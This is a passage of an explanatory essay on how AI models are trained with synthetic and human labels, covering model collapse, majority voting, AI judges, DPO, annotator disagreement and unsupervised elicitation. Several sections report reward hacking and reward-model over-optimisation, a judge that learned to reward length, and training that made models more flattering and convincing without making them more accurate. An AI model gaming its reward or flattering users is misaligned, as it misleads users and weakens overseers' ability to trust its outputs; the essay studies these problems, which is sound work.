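GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so keeping a fixed set of outside data prevented collapse in this experiment even though people hadn't written it. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly despite accumulation, and the models stopped drawing glasses and other accessories.

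### How serious the danger is

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it, including growing error, vanishing variance and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, because synthetic data had made the model worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had not happened, because the error had stopped growing.

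Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions wrongly assume that developers delete their old data. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, so the two papers are not independent. But the argument is sound, because companies keep their archives of human text and can test a new model before replacing the old one. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

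Researchers agree less about whether synthetic text reduces the benefit of further data. *Context Collapse* describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In practice, mixtures can work well. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study of web text rephrased by AI models. Models that trained on a mixture of rephrased and natural text reached the same loss with less training, but rephrased text by itself brought no such saving.

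An average score can hide the loss of rare cases, so some researchers now try to forecast that loss. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) estimates the chance that a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen fraction of its original level within a set number of training rounds. The calculation allows for groups that shrink in one round and recover in the next.

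### Filtering restores the gains

Keeping real data stops a model from getting worse, but improving it requires new information. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested whether filtering a model's outputs can supply it. They trained a small network on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was this accurate for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate to which it gave the highest probability was this accurate for only 19.2%, so the network's own probabilities did not help to pick out the accurate answers.

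They then trained new networks on the first one's answers. A network trained on 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times as many as in the original training set, was worse than the first. When a program kept only the answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

The filter does not have to be perfect. Let $p$ be the share of generated labels that are wrong, $\phi$ the share of right ones that the filter keeps, and $\psi$ the share of wrong ones that it keeps. In a simplified setting with two classes and unlimited data, training succeeds if

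$$p < p^* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}.$$

Below $p^*$, right labels outnumber wrong ones among those that survive the filter. Suppose 60% of the labels are wrong, and the filter keeps 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 labels, 36 right and 18 wrong ones remain. Here $p^* = 0.75$, so training succeeds. Without a filter, $p^*$ is 0.5, and the model would learn the wrong answers from the same data. As with faulty program checks, this assumes that the surviving mistakes are unrelated.

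A program that can check eigenvalues could also calculate them, so this experiment demonstrates the principle but doesn't save any labels. The second experiment, on news summaries, is closer to real use. Feng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2 model on an eighth of a large collection of articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. The best filter kept the eighth of the generated summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on these beat one trained on the entire professional set. But this filter needed a human summary of every article, and the final test also measured shared words.

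The other filters used no human summaries beyond those the models had been trained on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but choosing training examples by the probability Llama-3 gave them worked about as well as choosing at random. Using Llama-2's own probabilities worked better, and the resulting model beat the one that had written the summaries. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's probabilities favoured examples that were easy to learn from. Most of the articles were also new to the model, so the gain did not come from a fully closed loop. New inputs are also why depth models benefit from pseudo-labelled photographs.

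### Majority voting

For questions with short answers, a model can sometimes filter its own attempts. The program samples many answers to the same question, takes the most common one as the label, and rewards the attempts that match it. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority answer from 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time. Training on these labels makes the model's single answers match its majority answers more often.

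This does not violate the data processing inequality. The model's attempts already favoured the right answer, and training only makes it give that answer more consistently. The possible gain is limited to the difference in score between a single attempt and a vote, which was about nine points for DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the AIME competition. Once all the attempts agree, further training of this kind brings no improvement.

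If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting makes it less accurate. The majority of 25 attempts is right just 15% of the time, and training on those majority answers makes the wrong answer more common still. When a question has many possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common. A model that is right 30% of the time will usually choose correctly if its mistakes are scattered over dozens of different numbers, but wrongly if 35% of its attempts make the same mistake, such as forgetting to convert minutes to hours. Voting therefore removes scattered mistakes but reinforces any mistake that is more common than the right answer. It can also reward a model for giving the same answer to every question, since all the attempts would then agree.

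Training a model on its own majority-vote answers can produce large gains, but it's unclear how much of them comes from the voting. A 2025 method called test-time reinforcement learning more than doubled a mathematics model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by training it on the test questions without their answers. In Shao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority-vote rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 27.1 points, nearly as much as correct rewards did but only about six points more than random rewards. Most of the improvement may therefore have had little to do with which answer won the vote.

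Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Twenty-five letters of condolence will all be different, so there is no majority to find.

### How AI judges work

For open-ended writing, developers have a language model evaluate the outputs. Anthropic introduced an influential version of this method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Its five-step procedure was meant to make a model harmless without having people label harmful replies.

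1. The model replies to a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer.
2. The program shows the model its reply together with a written principle, such as an instruction to point out anything dangerous or unethical. The model writes a criticism and then a revised reply.
3. Engineers fine-tune the model on the revised replies.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each of many prompts, and a language model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices are preference data.
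5. Engineers train a reward model on the preference data and use its scores for reinforcement learning.

Besides the principles, which filled only a page or two, people had written many of the provocative prompts, and Anthropic still used human preferences to train the model to be helpful. The judge could apply a word like "unethical" only because it had learned from human writing how people use it.

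Many developers now use the fourth step by itself, for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity as well as harmlessness. Some of them skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. In the most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for a chosen reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

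where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the start of training, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. At first the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket is 1.39, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63. The formula is the same whether a person or a model chose $y_w$.

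A rubric splits the judgement into smaller questions. For a parent's question about a baby with a fever, it might give 5 points for advising when to seek urgent care, 3 for asking the baby's age and 2 for plain language. The judge decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of points earned:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. A reply that gives the urgent advice in plain language but does not ask the baby's age earns 0.7. Some teams give a reward only if the reply meets every criterion.

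Li and colleagues used a strict rubric reward of this kind and measured the judge's consistency by having it score 1,000 replies 16 times each. It gave the same verdict on every criterion all 16 times for only 24% of the replies. Training with this judge still worked well, even on tasks unlike those in the training set. They say this is because the disagreements were random and so largely cancelled out over many examples, as random errors in program checks do.

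| Method | What the AI model supplies | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Criticisms, revised replies, choices between replies | The principles, many of the prompts, preferences about helpfulness |
| AI-labelled preference data | The choice in each pair, and often the replies | The judge's instructions and usually a test set |
| Rubric rewards | A verdict on each criterion | The criteria, or the examples and instructions from which a model writes them |

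In all three methods, people also wrote most of the text that the judge learned from. The principles have since grown into long public documents. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and care, because more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Such a document lets people state a target once instead of labelling thousands of examples. But the more it relies on judgement, the more its effect depends on how a model interprets it.

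### What a fixed budget buys

An AI label costs far less than a human one, so comparing equal numbers of each is a poor way to judge which is the better value. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared them at equal spending instead. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) on two tasks, giving helpful replies and summarising Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then trained it with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

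For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model invented conversations in the style of randomly chosen characters and wrote two replies to each. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two replies 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict decided which was better. Judging accounted for nearly 99% of the cost. For the human data, the researchers assumed a price of $1.30 per example, based on what Anthropic had paid crowd workers for an earlier dataset. Prices between $1.00 and $1.60 led to the same conclusions.

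| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one synthetic example | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Synthetic examples for $1,000 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| Human examples for $1,000 | 769 | 769 |
| Budget at which human data beat the best synthetic result | $13,000, for two of three models | None tested |

The researchers compared synthetic and human data at five budgets from $100 to $1,000, and synthetic data did at least as well at every one. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or declined. On helpfulness, models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the human datasets, barely improved until the budget reached $13,000, which paid for 10,000 examples. Llama and Qwen then beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

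On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data, and a small amount of it made the model worse. Before this training, Qwen won 41% of comparisons with the reference summaries. After training on $300 worth of human examples it won 20%, and it needed about $7,800 worth to get back to 41%. With $15,600 worth it won 53%, still well below what synthetic data had achieved for a few hundred dollars.

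Combining the two sources usually worked less well than using the better one alone, when 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget was spent on human data. For Llama's summaries, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic result.

The human datasets differed greatly. Training on SHP, in which preferences are inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, made every model worse. A comment can score well because it is funny or easy to notice. The annotators for HelpSteer3, by contrast, followed explicit guidelines to compare replies from AI assistants.

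The main weakness of the study is that an AI judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scored all the results. Two of the researchers checked the judge by labelling 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and the other 76%. On summarisation, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, when chance alone would give about 50%, and the judge agreed with one of them 78% of the time and the other 66%. With so few comparisons, each of these figures could be off by more than ten points. The check could easily have missed a moderate preference in the judge for AI-style writing, which would favour the synthetic data.

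A second AI judge agreed with the first 84% of the time on helpfulness and 66% on summarisation. This is limited reassurance, because AI judges often make the same mistakes. The prices cover only running the generator and the judge, not the human data and computing power used to make them. The price comparison is still the relevant one for a team that can download both models.

### What biases a judge

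AI judges have well-documented biases. Many favour whichever reply comes first, and many favour longer replies. Randomising the order deals with the first problem, but with some loss of accuracy. If a judge picks the better reply 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second, random order makes it right 75% of the time, and neither reply systematically benefits from its position. Reordering doesn't remove the bias towards length, because the longer reply is longer in either position.

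A judge can pick up such a bias by accident. Li and colleagues were training a judge to recognise correct solutions in mathematics, code and logic. All of their correct examples came from Google's Gemini models, which wrote at length, and all of the incorrect ones came from Xiaomi's terser MiMo models, so the judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising, but its accuracy on a balanced test set stopped improving. The problem wasn't visible in the judge's written reasoning, which still appeared to check the mathematics. When the researchers balanced the sources, accuracy began to rise again.

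They argue that models tend to learn whichever pattern in the labels is easiest to learn, and length is much easier to detect than a mathematical error. The fix worked because someone had a set of correct labels in which length and correctness were unrelated. For essays or advice, only people can supply such a set.

### Too much of a good reward

A reward model that scores ordinary replies accurately can still become unreliable as the policy is trained for longer. Training moves the policy towards high-scoring replies, including unusual ones that were absent from the reward model's training data and get higher scores than they deserve. This is called over-optimisation, and it is reward hacking with a learned reward instead of a programmed one.

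In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward model. Asking people to score every stage of training would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of replies, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

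One way to optimise is to generate $n$ replies and keep the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy, the true score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the true score is 0.75 at $d = 1$, peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, and is back to zero at $d = 4$. For reinforcement learning the curve had a slightly different shape, $d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, but it also rose and fell. Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak.

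The experiment treated the large reward model's outputs as correct by definition, so it left out errors in the labels themselves. Real annotators make mistakes and disagree, and a reward model trained on their labels can be wrong even where it reproduces them perfectly.

Developers of recent models still have to allow for this. DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, after finding that more steps could lead to reward hacking. Banerjee and colleagues saw a similar decline with DPO, which has no separate reward model. As they increased the synthetic helpfulness data to $1,000 worth, Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its replies that stopped in mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. They recommend tracking unfinished replies as an easily measured warning sign, but a low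 rate does not prove that further training is safe. For Llama on the same task, the rate changed by only one percentage point.

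## Behaviours that only people's judgements define

A reward model that overrates a reply has made a mistake only because people would judge the reply differently. An error in a depth map doesn't depend on people's judgement, because distance can be measured. A laser scanner can show that a wall is five metres away even if everyone in the room guesses four. No instrument could show that a remark is offensive if everyone who hears it, including the people it is about, finds it harmless.

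People's judgement determines whether a reply is helpful, a summary is good or a refusal is acceptable. This is the best argument for human labels, because a renderer or a proof checker has nothing from which to compute these answers. People also decided that driving on the left is correct in Britain, but engineers can look that convention up in the law.

Individual annotators can be wrong even when people's judgements define the target. Someone who praises a summary may be tired, or may not have read the article. One label is a sample of what the relevant people would think, and it may be unrepresentative. Many targets also have a factual part. For example, whether a summary contradicts the article doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and a careful reader can get it wrong.

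Medical diagnosis involves both facts and human judgements. A radiologist who labels a scan "malignant" is estimating a fact, and a biopsy or the later course of the illness may provide a better label. This is useful because, as Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) point out in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, radiologists disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier reading of the same image. But outcomes arrive late, and patients whose scans look healthy rarely have a biopsy. A biopsy also can't determine how many false alarms are acceptable for each tumour found, so someone has to decide that.

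### Colour or shape?

A box holds equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. Asked to sort them into two piles, one person might sort by colour and another by shape. Both sortings are equally tidy, and no number of photographs of the objects would show which one is wanted. If someone says that the red circle belongs with the blue circle, that one remark is enough to show they want the objects sorted by shape.

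Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this. They assume that a few hidden factors $z$, such as colour and shape, generate each observation $x$. A disentangled representation is a list of numbers in which each number follows just one factor. The theorem covers two or more factors that vary independently, so that

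$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i), \qquad d > 1.$$

For any such factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ that scramble them without changing their overall distribution. Changing any one of the original factors changes all of the scrambled ones.

Suppose that hue $z_1$ and roundness $z_2$ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Define two new factors:

$$\hat{z}_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{z}_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

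The new factors are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Raising the hue from 0 to 1 while roundness stays at 0 changes both new factors from 0 to about 0.71. A program could start from the new factors, undo the mixing and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a learner that sees only the pictures cannot tell which pair is intended. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), even an infinite supply of pictures would not help.

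The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes that the learner receives only separate observations, whereas consecutive video frames would provide clues about which factors change together. The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have a structure that a well-chosen method can exploit, so the researchers do not conclude that the task is hopeless in practice.

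Their experiments suggest how hard it is, though. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of pictures. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. Some models were good, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without knowing the true factors.

Those true factors came from the programs that drew the pictures, not from annotators. The theorem therefore shows that something besides the observations must indicate which grouping is wanted, but it doesn't specify what. It can be an engineer's decision. For example, engineers train many image encoders to give the same output for a photograph and a recoloured copy of it, so that the encoders learn to ignore colour.

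Human supervision can also come from the people who took the photographs. Lao (2026), in *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, observes that an ordinary image search for "tiger" returns mostly centred animals in standard poses, and that a search for "cup" often returns cups with the handle on the right. Photographers chose those views. In data Lao presents, encoders of the DINO family classified objects better as the number of object-centred training photographs grew, and worse when the photographs were more general. Part of an encoder's apparent ability to discover objects without help may therefore come from people placing objects in the middle of the frame. Lao adds that some useful assumptions come from geometry and motion instead, as in depth estimation.

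### Why watching people is not enough

A machine cannot work out what people want just by observing what they do, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour, mistakes included. The behaviour is the policy $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

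Imagine a chess player who often gives away the queen and loses. At least four explanations fit.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Fairly sensibly, with blunders |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly these moves | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit that ignores all wants |

Observing more games won't rule any of them out. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because one possible planner produces the policy whatever the reward. This holds even if the observer already knows the person's behaviour perfectly, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

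Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such ambiguity, makes things worse here. The sensible explanation in the first row has to include a long description of human biases, while the other three need little more than a record of the behaviour. The reverse of the first row, a player who wants to lose and is bad at losing, is also almost as simple as the original, but such a player would need the opposite help. The researchers measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program for it, so the result depends somewhat on the programming language. Parts of the result rest on semi-formal arguments, not strict proofs.

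Ruling out the odd explanations takes an assumption about how people err, for instance that chess players generally try to win. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and note that people must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Existing methods for inferring rewards from behaviour work well on many narrow problems because engineers have built such assumptions into them.

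Labelling is also behaviour from which preferences have to be inferred. A click on "reply B is better" reveals a preference only if the annotator understood the question and tried to answer it. This is a much safer assumption than any about why someone upvoted a comment, which is one reason to ask people directly. It can still fail, as a closer look at annotators' disagreements shows.

### Whose judgement counts

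Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected an unusually large number of opinions on the same 350 chatbot conversations. In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe, and 123 raters in the United States each judged its final reply. The researchers excluded 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 marked just over 60% of replies as safe and 33% as unsafe, and were unsure about 6%.

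The raters agreed only weakly with one another. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.24 on this kind of safety data, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on politeness was higher, at 0.44.

A company expert had also labelled every conversation, and five more experts checked the result. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. Which label is wrong depends on what the labels are meant to measure. These experts write the rating guidelines, so they are the better authority on whether a reply breaks the company's rules, but not on whether ordinary users would find it harmful.

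Most projects collect three to five ratings per item and keep the majority label. Suppose that 40% of the relevant people consider a reply unsafe. A panel of three randomly chosen raters will then label it "unsafe" 35% of the time, so the label treated as ground truth depends on which raters were chosen. A large panel would almost always label it "safe", the same label it would give a reply that nobody objected to. If all 22 Latine raters in DICES had flagged a conversation and none of the other 82 had, the majority label would have been "safe".

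Some dissenting labels should be discarded. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted a short list of rules to each DICES rater's labels. A rule might be that a reply is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. Comparing the lists revealed three sources of disagreement.

- Some raters had misread the task. They marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot had replied safely.
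- Others had run into a gap in the instructions, which did not settle whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a harmful message, or whether a friendly follow-up question makes things worse.
- Some differences followed group lines. A user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, and older raters tended to accept it.

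Better training fixes the misreadings and better instructions close the gaps, but neither settles which generation a developer should follow. A majority vote does not distinguish between these three causes of disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues found rules for most of the demographic groups that identified replies the group considered unsafe but the overall majority did not. A model trained on majority labels would not learn those objections. Their method can detect only reasons to call a reply unsafe, so it misses groups that are more permissive than the majority. It also relies on an AI model to describe each conversation's content, and it cannot show why groups differ.

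Replacing the majority verdict with a separate verdict for each group also causes problems. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* found that demographic details were only weakly related to the safety ratings, so members of the same group also disagree considerably. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns that pooling people by group can hide those differences and turn predictions into stereotypes. Using AI labellers doesn't remove disagreement either. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label another safety dataset, every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples.

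### Is every ground truth constructed?

Högberg and colleagues go further, arguing that no ground truth is simply found, even when it comes from instruments. In one of their examples, scientists cataloguing fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had photographs of the spot from before and after the impact. They must therefore have labelled some recent craters "not fresh" because no spacecraft had photographed the spot in time. In another example, a model sorted Martian ground into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. The researchers then merged the types into 5, and a new model reached 92%. Neither set of labels is the true one, and a team choosing a landing site would have to decide which distinctions it needs.

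A well-known mushroom dataset shows how labelling choices can go unrecorded. It takes its labels from a field guide and classes species of unknown edibility as "poisonous". This is a sensible precaution for people who pick mushrooms to eat, but the dataset does not record which species these were, and researchers have since treated the two classes as fact.

Högberg and colleagues answer four objections.

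| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| A good dataset is the best available record of natural facts | Other defensible choices would have produced a different record |
| Experts can serve as oracles or as neutral sensors | Experts contradict one another and themselves |
| More data, or more kinds of data, will solve the problem | Models may improve, but the choices remain |
| Documenting every choice is too much work | It takes work, but without it people use datasets where they don't fit |

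They recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and checking whether the conclusions change.

The argument is convincing about choices such as the DAViD team's decision to measure depth to the eye behind a pair of glasses instead of to the lens. But "constructed" covers two different situations. Once the team has chosen the eye, the distance is fixed, and anyone with a good enough instrument can prove a label wrong. However carefully a team defines "offensive", though, it still has to ask people what qualifies, and the choice of people matters as much as the definition. Högberg and colleagues mention that OpenAI hired 40 contractors to help align an early GPT-3 model, and that OpenAI's own researchers described the group as "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect.

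### What raters get wrong

The first argument against human labels is their quality. Even in DICES, a carefully run project, about one in seven raters did work too poor to keep. Averaging across raters mostly cancels random carelessness, but not the weaknesses they share. The most troublesome of these is that people like replies that agree with them and sound sure.

A small preference of this kind can grow during training. Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over a candid one 60% of the time. A standard reward model then scores the flattering reply higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, apart from rescaling, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. This is similar to the rule that tied the Diplomacy agent to human play. If the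 original model gave the flattering reply half the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives it about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters' choices favoured the candid one.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which training on human feedback made language models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. It also lists flattery among the known faults that developers normally reduce with some form of supervision, so human labels both contribute to the problem and help reduce it.

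A reply is helpful if people would judge it good after checking the facts and living with the advice. A quick comparison on a screen gives only a rough estimate of that judgement, so raters can prefer a flattering reply that isn't helpful. Similarly, a rater who prefers a confident answer will usually withdraw that preference on learning that the answer was false. These errors are a reason to give raters more time and better information, but the standard is still people's judgement.

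### LIMA and its thousand examples

The other argument against human labels is that they may be redundant. The trillions of words used to train a network include many arguments about what is rude, helpful or well written, so the network may need only a cue about which kind of text to produce.

*LIMA* (2023) made this idea famous as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities from its initial training on text, and later training mainly teaches it which style to use with users. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 prompts and replies, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. They chose some examples from question-and-answer forums and wrote others themselves, keeping the prompts varied and the style of the replies uniform.

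Later work showed that the hypothesis is too vague to be simply right or wrong. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that nobody had precisely defined terms such as "knowledge", and proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory. It also describes critics who found that performance on many tasks keeps improving through substantial further training, which would be surprising if style were all that was missing. People also carefully selected and wrote LIMA's thousand examples, so the experiment was evidence only that fewer human labels are needed.

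### Labels that agree with each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without the thousand. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples so that the labels fit together. The score for a labelled set $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

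Each term in the sum measures how well the model $\theta$ can predict one label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as rating reply A above reply B and also B above A. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$.

Suppose a model must label four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. The labelling that marks honesty and correct code as more harmless scores highest because both choices fit the usual meaning of harmless, so the model can easily predict each from the other.

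Trying every labelling of a large set would take far too long, so a program searches step by step. It begins with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Occasionally it also keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the finished labels.

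| Task | Trained on the benchmark's labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting correct solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting true answers where misconceptions are common | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

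In the helpfulness benchmark, one annotator labelled each training example, while the correct test answers were the majority view of four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority preference slightly better than training on individual annotators' labels did. On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time.

The team also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs of replies that ICM had labelled. On average, this unsupervised assistant scored about the same as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. In an earlier version of the experiment, with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic reported that the unsupervised assistant won 60% of comparisons. In both cases the scores came from another Anthropic reward model,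 so they don't show which assistant people would prefer.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM could not solve. They imagined a reader who likes poems about the sun, and labelled the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one in each pair. ICM did no better than chance, because the model does not associate the sun with good poetry, and making its labels consistent with each other cannot reveal one reader's taste.

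As in the colour-and-shape problem, many labellings are coherent, and the pretrained model favours the one that matches how people usually write about the subject. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which such methods succeed when what the model learned in pretraining is a good approximation of the process that generated the data. It describes the labelling step as unsupervised but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised.

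### What the follow-ups found

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026), by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of the original ICM researchers, tested which parts of ICM matter. It found that a much simpler procedure does nearly as well. The model labels some examples, a program removes contradictions, and the model uses the result as examples when labelling the next batch. With about 2,000 training examples, fine-tuning on these labels closed 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. Starting from random labels closed 62% to 96% of the gap. Much of the improvement must therefore come from showing the model what kind of question it is answering, which resembles the gains from random rewards in mathematics.

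But with about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels gained roughly another ten percentage points. The self-labelling methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to about 50% to 55% accuracy. The researchers infer that large sets of correct labels add to what a model has already learned instead of only bringing it out. They did not test ICM with this many examples.

They also had trouble reproducing the original results. When they ran the published code on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Without correct labels, they would not have known when to stop. On the benchmark of common misconceptions, the rule against contradictions used the correct labels to determine which answers had to agree, so if the model was confident about one answer, the rule could supply the others.

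Canavan and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Shrivastava's, tested methods related to ICM, though not ICM itself, on data in which something other than the requested property stood out. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, it fell by less than five points with odd punctuation and less than two with a change of tense. When asked which statements in a political collection were true, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

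The methods were also overconfident where no correct answer exists. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and statements of political values, the models assigned about as much confidence to the values as to the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues admit that some of these tests are artificial. They worry most that such failures would go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to compare with.

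### Fewer labels, or none?

There is good evidence that a pretrained model needs few new labels for a quality that people have written about at length, such as ordinary helpfulness. Its training text already contains people's judgements of that quality, and eliciting them from the model can work better than asking one hurried annotator. This reduces the number of labels needed, but the model still depends on people's judgements.

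People still have to supply what the training text cannot. Someone has to name the quality to be judged, and Wen and colleagues themselves expect people to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended. Private tastes, a company's own rules and opinions that have changed since the training text was written all present the same problem as the poems about the sun. Disagreement is harder still, because a search for one coherent set of labels returns only one point of view. Where DICES raters split by generation, the labels would have to favour some raters' views over others', and none of these studies tested which.

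## What human labellers do now, and how many labels are enough

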